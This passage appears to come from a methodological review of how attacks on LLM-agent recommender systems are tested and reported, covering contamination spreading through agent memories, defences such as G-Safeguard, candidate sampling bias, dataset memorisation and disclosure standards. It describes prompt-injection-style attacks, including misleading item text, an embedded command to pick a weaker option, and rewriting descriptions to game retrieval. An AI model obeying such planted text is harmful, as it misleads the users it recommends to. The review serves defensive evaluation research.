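| 2 | 0.5 | 22.4 → 3.9 | 48.0 → 42.7 | 65.8 → 28.9 | 70.7 → 19.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 30.3 → 11.2 | 76.9 → 56.4 | 59.2 → 32.9 | 87.2 → 76.9 |

G-Safeguard protected users in every setting. Its effect on films ranged from a 3-point increase in ASR with *k* = 1 to a 25-point reduction with *k* = 3, so a team that tested only one candidate count could have concluded either that it protects films or that it doesn't.

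When the catalogue shrank from 200 films to 50, G-Safeguard's benefit for films grew from 5 to 21 points, while T-Guard's fell from 51 to 10. A defence's benefit in one catalogue is therefore weak evidence about its benefit in another. Because the attacks differed, these results don't show that one defence suits small catalogues better.

BlindGuard moderately reduced contamination among users in most settings but had little effect on contamination among films, except with 50 films. M-Guard's benefit grew faster at higher *k*, but its final size did not consistently rise or fall with *k*. Hu and colleagues did not measure recommendation quality with the defences running.

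### A model of infection and recovery

These simulations take a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues tried to predict from the settings alone which systems would be most vulnerable. They used an epidemic model in which recovery gives no immunity, so an agent that loses the planted content can pick it up again.

Let *u* be the contaminated share of user agents and *v* the contaminated share of film agents. (The paper uses ρ for these shares as well as for catalogue concentration.) The model is

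change in *u* ≈ β₁(1 − *u*)[1 − (1 − *v*)^*k*] − *u*[(1 − *v*)*k*γ + *r*]

change in *v* ≈ β₂(1 − *v*)[1 − (1 − *u*)^(ρ*k*)] − *v*[(1 − *u*)ρ*k*γ + *r*]

The part before the minus sign describes infection. A clean user agent meets *k* films, and 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k* is the chance that at least one is contaminated. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how easily users and films pick up the content. The part after the minus sign describes recovery. A contaminated user agent meets (1 − *v*)*k* clean films on average, γ sets how much each of them helps, and *r* adjusts for recovery that does not depend on contacts. More links therefore promote both infection and recovery, because they bring an agent into contact with more contaminated and clean agents.

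To get a formula they could calculate without a simulation, Hu and colleagues assumed that only the original attackers spread the content. The predicted odds of contamination, meaning the number of contaminated agents for each clean one, are then

[1 − (1 − α)^*x*] / [(1 − α)*x*γ + *r*]

where α is the share of attackers in the other group and *x* is the number of contacts per turn, which is *k* for users and ρ*k* for films. The formula absorbs β₁ and β₂ into the other constants.

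Its predictions depend heavily on the ratio of *r* to γ. The next table gives the odds for user agents, multiplied by γ, when a quarter of the films are attackers.

| *r*/γ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Most contaminated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | *k* = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | *k* = 2 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | *k* = 3 |

The same formula can thus predict that more candidates make users safer, that they make users less safe, or that users are least safe with two. Hu and colleagues fitted γ and *r* to the simulated rankings separately for each attack and each group. With that much freedom, a good match would be only weak evidence for the model.

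Even so, the match was uneven across goals, groups and phases, and Hu and colleagues call the formula over-simplified. It ignores contamination that victims pass on, which can make up most of the total. In the misinformation test with *k* = 2 and 100 films, 62.5% of the benign films were contaminated, so about 72% of all films, including the attackers, carried planted content. A user agent that met two films had a 92% chance of meeting at least one contaminated film, compared with 44% under the formula.

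The published rates allow another test of the formula, which predicts equal contamination among films whenever ρ*k* is equal. Two of the tested settings, *k* = 1 with 100 films and *k* = 2 with 200 films, both give one contact per turn. Their ASRs were fairly close for misinformation (56.6% and 48.0%) but differed widely for the attack that maps links first (27.6% and 70.7%).

That attack targets well-connected films, so it is a hard case for a model that treats all films alike. Hu and colleagues justify this treatment by arguing that the film agents have nearly equal numbers of contacts, but elsewhere they suggest that BlindGuard may fail on films because those numbers vary so much. The variation affects the prediction even when the average stays the same. If every film has two contacts, 44% of films meet an attacker in a turn, but if half have four and half have none, only 34% do.

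### Confounders and chance

Changing *k* also changes the user agent's task. The agent says whether it likes or dislikes one film, chooses between two, or ranks three, and the prompts differ accordingly. An agent that compares two films may well write a longer explanation than one that judges a single film, which could affect how much planted content enters its memory. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this confounder. Their results therefore show the combined effect of more links and a different task.

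A follow-up could separate the two by asking every user agent to rank three films while letting it update the descriptions of one, two or all three. The task would stay the same, and only the number of films the agent can affect would change. This would properly test the user agent's influence on films, but it would not isolate the number of films that can affect the user agent.

Changing the catalogue has a similar problem because resampling the films changes how interactions are distributed among them. One catalogue may include a few popular films while another has none. A difference between catalogues of 50 and 200 films could then come from those popular films rather than the average concentration.

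Chance could also explain the irregular results. Hu and colleagues describe user contamination in the misinformation test as non-monotonic in *k*, meaning it does not consistently rise or fall. The three ASRs are 31.6%, 32.2% and 30.3%. These percentages fit a group of 76 benign users, so the highest and lowest differ by only one or two agents. Even if the agents were independent, the standard error of a difference between two such rates would be about 7.5 points, so it would be more accurate to call the rates indistinguishable.

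The increase among films is harder to dismiss, but it may still be due to chance. In the same test, the ASR rose from 48.0% with 200 films to 76.9% with 50, a difference of 29 points with a standard error of about 8 if the films were independent. They are not, and a correlation of just 0.05 between any two films in a run would raise the standard error to about 17 points, so the difference would no longer be clear. Repeating the test with different seeds would settle whether the increase is real.

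### Eight elements of reproducibility

Hu and colleagues conclude that a single ASR says too little about a recommender of this kind. They recommend that reports also cover eight elements:

1. Candidate count.
2. Catalogue concentration.
3. Phase, meaning early growth or final level.
4. The victim's role, user or item.
5. The share of attackers in each role.
6. The style of the attack.
7. The language model's safety training.
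8. The task and the agents' instructions.

They have direct evidence for the first six, with the caveats above. For the seventh, they repeated the misinformation attack with four other models and found that systems built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were harder to attack than those built on Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 4 Maverick. They attribute this mainly to better safety training and broader knowledge, which help an agent correct false content when it rewrites its memory. But the models differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the default judge, and its verdicts could be biased in either direction if it judged memories it had written.

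The eighth element did not vary across the runs, which all use films. An agent may resist a false claim about a well-known film more easily than one about an obscure product.

Seeds and the judge's configuration are not among the eight, although both belong on the list.

### The arrangement of the links

Two systems can have the same number of links arranged differently. In a star, everything passes through a central agent, while in a mesh, agents affect one another directly. AgentCF is a mesh between users and films. Hu and colleagues also adapted a recommender with a central hub, but left it out of their plots because its workflow differs in too many other ways. Their results therefore cover only how densely agents are linked within one layout, and the evidence on different layouts comes from other kinds of agent system.

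*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the misinformation attack, tested groups of six agents that answered questions, then revised their answers after reading their neighbours' answers. One of the six argued for wrong answers. The table gives the other five agents' average accuracy over three runs, mostly after ten rounds.

| Layout | Facts, first round (%) | Facts, tenth round (%) | Common sense, tenth round (%) | Maths, tenth round (%) |
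|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
| Cycle | 93.9 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 |
| Complete (every agent linked to every other) | 94.1 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, and Hu and colleagues cite them for the view that sparser networks are safer. The sparse chain did best on facts and common sense, which fits that view. But the complete layout, with all 15 possible links among six agents, did better on facts than the cycle, which has 6. One plausible reason is that each honest agent in the complete layout also reads four other honest agents, which outnumber the attacker.

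Agents answer the first round before reading anything from their neighbours, so the differences of 1 to 2 points between layouts in that round are noise. The final range across layouts is far larger than this on facts, at 17 points, but not much larger on maths, at 3 points. The complete layout's lead on maths is therefore weak evidence.

Hu and colleagues report that the original study of the attack on well-connected agents found stars and trees more vulnerable than meshes and rings, because content that reaches a hub quickly spreads to many agents. This agrees with the star's poor results on facts. Hu and colleagues also report that the original study of the attack on personal information found more leakage in denser layouts and at shorter distances from the attacker. In that study, changing the language model changed the amount of leakage but not the ranking of the layouts.

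However, the ranking of layouts can change with the benchmark. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares layouts on several benchmarks of harmful tasks. On BrowserART, which uses browser agents, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than any other multi-agent layout and fewer than a single agent (10.0%). On OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate a computer, the single agent completed 4.5% of the harmful tasks, the star 9.1%, the mesh 13.6% and the chain 15.9%.

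The OS-Harm percentages would fit 2, 4, 6 and 7 tasks out of 44, so the star's advantage over the mesh may be a difference of two tasks. The study's explanation for the wider differences is that layouts affect which agent sees enough of a task to refuse it. Agents in a mesh see the whole task while planning, but an agent in a chain may see only a harmless-looking part. This mechanism has little to do with contamination spreading through memories, so these rankings are probably weak evidence about a recommender like AgentCF.

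### Herding without an attacker

Agents can also mislead one another when none of them is hostile. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Each agent chose four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents exchanged no messages and were linked only by a public count of earlier recommendations.

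For each of 13 models, the team ran one population without counts and 16 populations of 720 agents with counts. The titles appeared in random order in eight of the 16, and the most recommended songs came first in the other eight. All 16 started with counts at zero and used the same songs, model and settings.

Two random halves of the population recommended almost the same songs without counts, but populations that started identically ended up with clearly different favourites when counts were shown. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity without counts did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when songs were in random order and for all 13 when popular songs came first. Models that reason before answering were less affected on average.

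This is some of the best evidence on how much repeated runs of an agent-based recommender can differ. Random differences between 720 agents mostly cancel out when the agents aren't linked, but linking them lets later agents copy those differences, so adding agents does not average them away. The effect may be a different size in AgentCF, where agents read descriptions instead of counts and act many times. But later agents in an attack test also build on early random choices, and someone comparing one run at *k* = 2 with one run at *k* = 3 could easily mistake the influence of those choices for an effect of *k*.

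Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce the overall variation among the models without reasoning. Listing popular songs first raised the average divergence from independent choices by 65%, and increased it for 12 of the 13 models. Most models showed little preference for early positions when there were no counts, so position alone probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

Hashemi and colleagues also let agents choose 12 songs instead of four. This made the populations less herd-like and more similar to one another, although the main patterns remained. This result does not contradict the finding that more candidates help contamination spread, because the two settings work differently. A song agent that reads 12 of 48 songs is more likely to consider some that are not yet popular, whereas an AgentCF user that encounters a third film has one more description to read and one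 more to rewrite. A report that gives only the number of items per agent leaves out whether the agent chose them, what it saw before choosing, and which of them it could change.

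## Which facts about the catalogue and candidate list must be disclosed?

A recommender with 10,000 items can't show them all to a language model, so it first cuts the catalogue down to a short list. It removes items that break some rule, retrieves those that seem to suit the user, ranks them and adds some text about each. A promoted or harmful item has to get through all of these steps before a user sees it. In tests, researchers often replace retrieval with a random draw to save computing time. Two teams that build the list differently can therefore run the same attack on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

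The chance that the system recommends an item is the chance that the item gets onto the candidate list, multiplied by the chance that the model then picks it. Suppose retrieval lists a planted item for 5% of users, and the model picks it 60% of the time when it is listed. Then 3% of users are recommended the item, but a test that adds it to every list by hand would report 60%. Both figures are useful as long as the report makes clear which one it gives. The same distinction applies to attack success rates for all agents and for exposed agents only.

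### Filtering and retrieval

Filters can remove an attack before the test starts. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. They kept only accounts with at least five posts or comments, which reduced the number of accounts from 175,021 to 79,643, and never recommended a forum that an account had already visited. Both rules are ordinary practice, but in an attack test the first would delete any fake account with fewer than five posts or comments, and the second would hide a planted item from everyone who had already interacted with it.

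Retrieval can limit the candidates more strictly. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested agents that help a simulated reader find a book in a catalogue of up to 20,000. Some agents had a keyword search that returns only the 20 best matches. Others had a structured search that filters by fields such as genre and language, then shows pages of 20 books sorted by popularity or date. An agent with keyword search cannot see the book ranked 21st for a query, while an agent with structured search can reach the 21st result by opening the second page.

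Only three of the agents' 24,644 final recommendations named a book that no search had returned, and all three were invalid. In a system like this, an attack on an item's text has no effect unless a search returns the item.

The sort order matters because it determines which books fall within the cut-off, even if the model has no preference for early positions like the one seen with tool lists. Structured search also concentrated recommendations on the most popular suitable books far more than keyword search did. An attacker who could inflate the popularity figure would presumably gain more from structured search, while one who could edit descriptions might gain more from keyword search. A report should therefore give the retrieval method, the fields it searches, the sort order and the cut-off.

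### Ranking against a random sample

Many academic tests skip retrieval. They mix an item the user chose with a random sample of other items and check how highly the system ranks the chosen item. This shortcut can badly mislead a team testing whether an attack promotes an item.

Suppose an attack lifts an item to rank 500 in a catalogue of 10,000. Users see only the top ten, so none of them see this item. But the evaluators rank it against only 99 randomly drawn alternatives. About 5% of the other items in the catalogue (499 of 9,999) rank above it, so the sample contains 4.9 of them on average, and the promoted item places around sixth. It reaches the top ten whenever the sample contains fewer than ten higher-ranked items, which happens about 97% of the time.

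The calculation comes from *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2021). If an item has true rank *r* among *n* items and the team draws *m* alternatives uniformly, with repeats allowed, the number of alternatives ranked above it follows a binomial distribution with *m* draws and probability (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1). The item's rank in the sample is that number plus one. The table applies this to a catalogue of 10,000 items.

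| True rank | In top ten against 99 alternatives (%) | Against 200 (%) | Against 999 (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| 500 | 97 | 46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 47 | under 1 | 0 |

If users see only ten items, an attack that lifts an item from rank 1,000 to rank 500 makes no difference to them, but in a test with 99 alternatives the item's top-ten rate would rise from 47% to 97%. An attack that lifts an item from rank 90 to rank 5 puts it in front of every user, but the same test would miss the change because the top-ten rate would be practically 100% both before and after.

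More seeds don't help, because the error is a bias that stays the same however many samples the team averages. In Krichene and Rendle's toy example, one of three recommenders has ten times the average precision of the others on the full catalogue. Against 99 sampled alternatives, its average precision is the lowest of the three, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. (With one relevant item per case, average precision is the mean of 1 divided by that item's rank.) In their MovieLens experiment, the worst recommender scored best on the sampled measures.

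They suggest a simple correction, which scales the sampled rank back up to the size of the catalogue:

estimated rank = 1 + (*n* − 1)(sampled rank − 1)/*m*

With five better rivals in the sample, the promoted item's estimated rank is 506, close to its true rank. The corrected test would place it in the top ten only when the sample contained no better rival, which happens in about 0.6% of draws. But the estimate cannot fall between 1 and 102. For an item at true rank 50, 61% of samples would contain no better rival, and the corrected test would then rank it first.

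Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this weakness at the top of the list a blind spot and propose better estimators. A dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), defends sampling because real catalogues can contain tens of millions of items, and proposes an adaptive method. Krichene and Rendle advise avoiding sampling where possible. Their advice seems right for attack tests, at least when a conventional program does the ranking, because scoring a few thousand items takes little compute and the top of the list is what matters. It is much harder to follow if a language model has to read every item.

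Sampling candidates can change the order of real systems, depending on the systems and the data. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies* (2021) reviews earlier experiments on MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings. The order of three models changed with the evaluation method in one experiment, but the order of two models stayed the same in another. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) compared six models that predict a user's next interaction. On three of four datasets, at least one pair of models swapped places when the models ranked the full catalogue instead of 20 sampled candidates. Scores can change a lot even when the order doesn't. When *Style4Rec* (2025), a study of online shopping, ranked all 2,991 products instead of 101 candidates, every accuracy measure fell by 0.165 to 0.197. None of these comparisons included an attack.

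How a team draws the alternatives matters as well as how many it draws. *REPREC* (2026) uses 200 alternatives per user, half drawn uniformly and half in proportion to popularity, and fixes them before training so that every method ranks the same ones. Suppose the 499 items that outrank the promoted item account for 40% of all interactions. A uniform sample of 200 would contain about ten of them, but the mixed sample would contain about 45, so the promoted item would fall from around 11th place to around 46th. Krichene and Rendle's correction assumes uniform draws, so it wouldn't fix this difference. A saved file of the candidate lists would show how the team drew them.

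### Five options or a whole catalogue

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models about five options and asked for the best. Their benchmark, BiasRecBench, covers reviewing papers, shopping and hiring, with 200 cases in each. One option is objectively best and the others are slightly worse. A shopping alternative, for example, misses exactly one of the customer's requirements. The researchers added misleading text to one of the weaker options, or moved that option to the first or last place, and checked whether the model still picked the best. They averaged three runs at a temperature of 0.7.

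The table shows the share of shopping cases in which each model picked the best product, before and after the change.

| Change to a weaker product | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claim of high sales | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Invented famous brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
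| Command to choose it | 86.5 → 40.5 | 92.5 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 88.0 |
| First or last place | 86.5 → 87.5 | 92.0 → 94.0 | 86.0 → 83.0 | 89.5 → 89.5 |

A plain claim about sales misled all four models, while an explicit command badly misled only one. Moving the option changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points in each of the three domains. Item text mattered more than position here, so a report should include the text the model saw and mark which parts an attacker could write.

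Some of the smaller differences are hard to interpret because the starting accuracy varies between tests. In the hiring cases, Gemini 3 Pro picked the best candidate from 56.5% to 91.0% of the time before the researchers added any text, depending on which bias they were about to test. Something other than the added text must have differed between those tests, perhaps the set of cases.

The results also depend on how good the alternatives are. In hiring, the best candidate meets all three criteria and the others normally meet two. A command to choose a weaker candidate reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 61.5%, but accuracy stayed at 99.0% when the weaker candidates met only one criterion. Tang and colleagues conclude that an easy choice can hide a model's weakness, which seems right. Randomly drawn alternatives, most of which would suit the user poorly, could therefore make a model look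 much more resistant than it is when the choice is close.

Before the command in that experiment, GPT-4o picked the best candidate in 85% of cases, the future target in 13% and any other candidate in 2%. If the target had been chosen at random from four similar candidates, it should have been picked in about 4% of cases. Either the target was usually the strongest of the weaker candidates, or the real choice was often between fewer than five. Publishing the pools with the results would let readers check which explanation is right.

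Tang and colleagues list the small candidate pool as a limitation. The pool guarantees that the model sees the doctored item, so the benchmark measures how easily the item misleads the model, but not how the item got onto the list.

In the *RecoAtlas* benchmark (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a shopping request, such as equipment for a beginner guitarist, and searches a large catalogue instead of choosing from a short list. Its tools find relevant products, suggest complementary ones and remove near-duplicates. The agent must then recommend three to seven products. Its score is the share of a hidden set of products that it recovers. The hidden set contains products that a real customer bought or rated highly within one week.

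On 1,960 requests for musical instruments, a model with the tools recovered 11.6% of the hidden products. The same model recovered 0.9% when it had no tools and read a sample of the catalogue in its prompt. A fixed program that used the tools without a language model recovered 4.4%. These low percentages exaggerate how poor the recommendations are, because only exact matches count and a suitable guitar strap from another brand scores zero. The differences still show that a model's recommendations depend strongly on how it accesses the catalogue.

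RecoAtlas doesn't test attacks, but its design suggests one that a five-option test would miss. Its basic relevance tool compares the meaning of the request with that of each product's text. A seller who rewrote a description to match common requests might get the product retrieved more often, whether or not the new text also affected the model's final choice. The benchmark also has a version of this tool trained on customers' behaviour, and the two versions could differ in how vulnerable they are to such text. Anyone testing this attack would therefore need to disclose which version they used.

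### How much does catalogue size matter?

The best direct evidence on agents that search suggests that catalogue size does not affect their success rate very much. Narasimhan and Narasimhan ran the same book requests with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 books. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 lowered the success rate by 4.2 points with keyword search and by 0.8 points with structured search. Retrieval became much harder, since a fixed keyword query found a suitable book for 106 of 135 requests in the small catalogue and only 73 in the large one. The agents made up most of the difference by searching more.

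Success depended far more on what the simulated reader revealed than on catalogue size. Agents succeeded 97.5% of the time when the reader stated every requirement at the start, 75.6% when the agent had to ask for most of them, and 28.3% when the reader never stated some of them. These averages exclude requests that no book could satisfy. The type of simulated reader also had a larger effect than catalogue size. Replacing the rule-based reader with a language model lowered one agent's success by 7.4 or 10.2 points, depending on which language model was used.

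The scale test covered only three open-weight agents, and only requests in which the reader would reveal everything if asked. The keyword effect is fairly clear if the sample is the individual requests (95% interval 1.3 to 7.0 points), but not if it is the 13 templates behind them (*p* = 0.42). Requests from the same template are not independent, just as agents in one simulation are not.

These results measure task success, and safety could respond differently to a larger catalogue. The median number of suitable books grew from 10 in a catalogue of 5,000 to 40 in one of 20,000, so their share stayed at 0.2%. A single planted book's share would fall from one in 5,000 to one in 20,000. It may still come up just as often if the attacker has written its description to match a common query, but the larger catalogue should offer some protection if the attack relies on an agent finding the book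 by chance. In AgentCF, catalogue size also changes how often each film interacts with a user agent, so the τ-Rec-Books figures are weak evidence about contamination there.

### Items the model already knows

Hu and colleagues tested attacks with films from MovieLens, and a model may already know a good deal about those films before it reads their descriptions. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) gave models a film's ID number from MovieLens-1M and a few worked examples, then asked for the film's title. GPT-4o correctly named 80.8% of the 3,883 films, Llama 3.1 405B 15.1% and Llama 3.2 1B 1.9%. GPT-4o also reproduced 9.4% of the records of who rated which film.

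The figures depend heavily on the prompt. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for better prompts and raised the share of films recovered from the 1B model to 18.1%. Yet the same method recovered less than 0.1% of the user and rating records, compared with the 11.0% and 6.5% the earlier study reported for that model. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) showed three other models all but the last of each user's interactions and asked for the missing one, which they got right only 0.03% to 0.22% of the time. It is therefore well established that some models have memorised parts of the film list, but much less clear that they have memorised people's ratings.

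Knowledge of the films could help an agent reject a false description, such as one that presents *Toy Story* as a brutal war film. The agent doesn't need to recall a film's number in a data file to do this. Colacicco and colleagues found a possible sign of such knowledge when they trained simple classifiers on a small Llama model's internal activity. The classifiers separated real film titles from invented ones with 92% to 94% accuracy. The researchers caution that this may not reflect memorisation of the dataset, but an agent that can tell real films from invented ones might resist some false descriptions either way.

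These studies measured recall and recognition, not resistance to attack. A direct test would run the same attack on well-known films, on films released after the model's training data ends, and on invented titles with equally detailed descriptions. If contamination rose from the first group to the last, MovieLens results would overstate resistance to attack in a shop whose products are unfamiliar to the model. Familiarity should help less against an attack that plants a preference in a user agent, such as a new liking for horror, because the model knows nothing that contradicts it.

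A model's familiarity with a dataset can also distort comparisons of usefulness. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared recommenders built on a language model before and after it was trained on a mixture that included a tenth of the dataset later used for testing. Leaked data from the same domain produced accuracy gains that didn't reflect better recommendations, while data from unrelated domains usually reduced accuracy. If a defence appears not to reduce ranking quality, that might therefore be partly because the model remembers the dataset. The model's training cut-off and the dataset's release date are easy to disclose, and they at least show whether leakage was possible.

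### Data from people and data from agents

The interaction records may come from people or agents, whose patterns can differ. On Moltbook, where agents produced all the activity, Li, Han and Zhang tried to predict which new forums an agent would join. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than a standard method that learns each user's tastes. A method that looks for forums with overlapping membership worked best, and adding the agents' written personas didn't help.

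If this pattern holds elsewhere, an attacker in a system populated by agents might gain more by making an item popular than by matching it to particular users. This is only a plausible guess, because the study covers one platform over ten weeks and its data show where agents posted but not what they saw.

Many tests mix real and generated data. The AgentCF simulations start from people's ratings and purchases, but agents then write all the memories. RecoAtlas takes its hidden sets from real customers, but GPT-5.6 checked the sets and wrote the requests. In τ-Rec-Books, a program generated the requests, and Narasimhan and Narasimhan have not validated their simulated reader against people. Describing any of these tests only as "based on real data" would not tell readers which parts were real.

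## What do papers report today, and what would a sufficient report contain?

Most published tests of agent security probably don't report enough for readers to judge their random error. According to Bounite and Iklassov, a 2026 survey by Pathade, Pawar and Patil found that most papers report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defences incorrectly. Bounite and Iklassov give no percentages in their summary of the survey. Bjarnason and colleagues make the same complaint about capability tests.

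As a rough figure, the review *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that 18% of papers include some measure of consistency. It names 18 such papers, which implies a total of about 100. The share that repeated an attack test is probably much smaller, because the 18 include papers that tried other prompts or models, and one that reported a stable response time. Most of the 18 use agents for security work, such as finding software flaws, and don't attack the agents themselves.

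Papers also differ in what they call success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found several versions of attack success rate (ASR), the most common metric in the literature it covers. One counts a success if any of several reworded prompts works. Another, the injection success rate, counts malicious records that enter an agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on them. The contamination rate that Hu and colleagues report for recommenders is close to the injection success rate and does not measure the share of users whose recommendations were altered.

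Only 19 of the papers in that survey that reported an ASR also measured how useful the agent remained under the same attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that most evaluations also omit false alarms, and that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

None of these counts is specific to recommenders. Multi-agent systems of any kind are a small part of the literature. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) selected 22 studies. Six were on multi-agent systems, and seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks it reviewed were for single agents.

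### Reporting rules and failed runs

Two teams can report different numbers just because they follow different reporting rules. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reproducibility standard for research on agents, lists 37 such discrepancies. Of these, 22 concern task success, nine concern cost or token counts, and six concern timing.

The evidence behind the 37 varies in strength. In five cases, someone scored the same output under two rules, so the rule alone must explain the gap. Another 13 compare the same model and workload across different runs or reports, so variation between runs could account for some of the difference. The other 19 are weaker evidence because they show that conventions differ, but not how much that changes a result.

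Some papers state their limits clearly. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, says that it tested the defence's components in a single run with one seed, and makes no claim about other seeds. It doesn't pool attack success across benchmarks, because the benchmarks define success differently. It also reports the rate of technical failures, such as timeouts, separately, and moves any result with a failure rate above 5% out of the main table.

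The 5% ceiling is easy to apply but crude. In the tool-name experiment by Karamchandani and colleagues, 5.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs failed under the neutral names. The rule would move that result out of the main table, although the conclusion held however the team counted the failures. A result with 4% failed runs would stay in, even if the paper's claim depended on a difference of three points. Reporting the range of possible results is more informative than applying a fixed cut-off.

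### An audit of the connectivity study

Hu and colleagues' study is a good test case because it provides the main direct evidence on attacks against multi-agent collaborative filtering. The table lists what the paper reports and what another team would still need to reproduce the results.

| Item | Stated in the paper | Left open by its text |
|---|---|---|
| System | AgentCF, with the changes for each candidate count | Exact prompts |
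| Agent model | Qwen3-235B-A22B, through Amazon Bedrock | Dated version, temperature |
| Hardware | Server type, four L4 graphics processors, operating system, library versions | Bedrock's own hardware |
| Data | MovieLens-100K; 100 users; 50, 100 or 200 films | Which users and films the sampling picked |
| Attackers | Share in each group, way of taking control, limits on their access | Which agents they control in each run |
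| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5, its inputs and its two labels | Prompt, decoding settings, error rates |
| Metric | Contaminated benign agents divided by all benign agents, by group and turn | Where the early phase ends |
| Runs | Curves over turns | Seeds, number of runs behind each curve |
| Failed calls | Nothing | How they count |
| Raw outputs | Link to the code | Whether saved memories and verdicts come with it |

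The last column covers only the text of a ten-page conference paper. Hu and colleagues say their repository has the run scripts and the full software environment, which could fill many of these gaps. It probably can't fill two of them, the judge's error rates and statistical significance across seeds, because Hu and colleagues leave both to future work.

The hardware entry is the most detailed in the paper, down to the kernel version, but it may be one of the least useful. Bedrock generated the agents' text on Amazon's machines, so the team's server mainly ran the simulator and, presumably, the detectors used in some defences. The agent model's version and temperature are far more likely to affect an ASR, and they take less space to report.

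A link to a repository may not identify the code a paper used, because the owners can change it after publication. For the benchmarks they used, Bounite and Iklassov give the commit, an identifier for one exact saved version. They also released a script that reruns their analyses on the saved results and compares each output with the expected one. The script can confirm that the published figures follow from the saved results, but not that a new run of the agents would produce similar results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* makes the broader point that public materials don't by themselves establish that a result is reproducible.

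### Standards and proposals

Researchers have little official guidance on how to report such a test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) looked for reporting standards for eleven kinds of research and found none for five of them, including simulation and language-model evaluation, which a test of recommender agents combines. The review's search wasn't exhaustive, so other standards may exist. Studies of those five kinds also left out details of their methods most often.

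*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could become a reference, but it is still a draft. It proposes 55 metrics in four groups, along with methods for static, dynamic and attack-defence tests. Han, Chen and colleagues work at China Mobile and wrote it for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft's intended status is informational and it expires on 6 January 2027, so nobody is obliged to follow it.

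Researchers have made more specific proposals, which are equally voluntary. Bounite and Iklassov suggest a one-page card for each result. The card lists the seeds, the keys that set the order of tools, and a fingerprint of the test program (a short code that changes if anyone edits the program). It also gives the share of verdicts that change on an identical rerun, the effect of each arbitrary setting, the share of failed runs, and the share of cases in which the agent used a tool.

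*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do, recommends recording the exact model identifier, prompts, budgets, tasks, timestamps and scorers for every run on a hosted model, along with fingerprints of the raw results. It also recommends withholding or reconciling a number if two versions of it disagree. That rule would apply to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose counts and percentages of harmful answers contradict each other.

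These proposals are for agents in general, so they don't include the number of films each user agent sees or the number of users per film. The eight elements that Hu and colleagues recommend cover those settings but omit seeds and the judge. Shaw lists judge calibration among the measurements that the whole field leaves out. A report on a recommender test needs to include those settings, the seeds, the judge and its calibration.

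### A one-page disclosure record

The record below combines these items for a test of a defence in a bookshop recommender. Every entry is invented, including the models and the results.

| Field | Minimum | Desirable addition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Defence F lowers contamination among user agents | Claim and analysis fixed on 1 May 2026, before the runs |
| System and versions | Simulator commit 4e1b7c; agent model M, version of 2 March 2026, from provider P; temperature 0.7; all prompts; runs on 4–9 May 2026 | Full software environment |
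| Network layout | Users and books affect each other directly; both descriptions change after each choice; users exchange no messages | Log of which agent read which text |
| Candidate count (*k*) | 2 | Same test at *k* = 3 |
| Catalogue concentration (ρ) | 1 (100 users, 100 books) | Number of contacts for each book |
| Catalogue | Public book ratings; list of the users and books in each pair of runs; rival books drawn uniformly and shown in random order | Same test with invented titles |
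| Attackers | 25 users and 25 books, drawn afresh for each pair; they plant a taste for lighthouse novels and do not adapt to F | Full attack text; an attacker that adapts to F |
| Internet access | None | If agents have access, copies of the pages they read |
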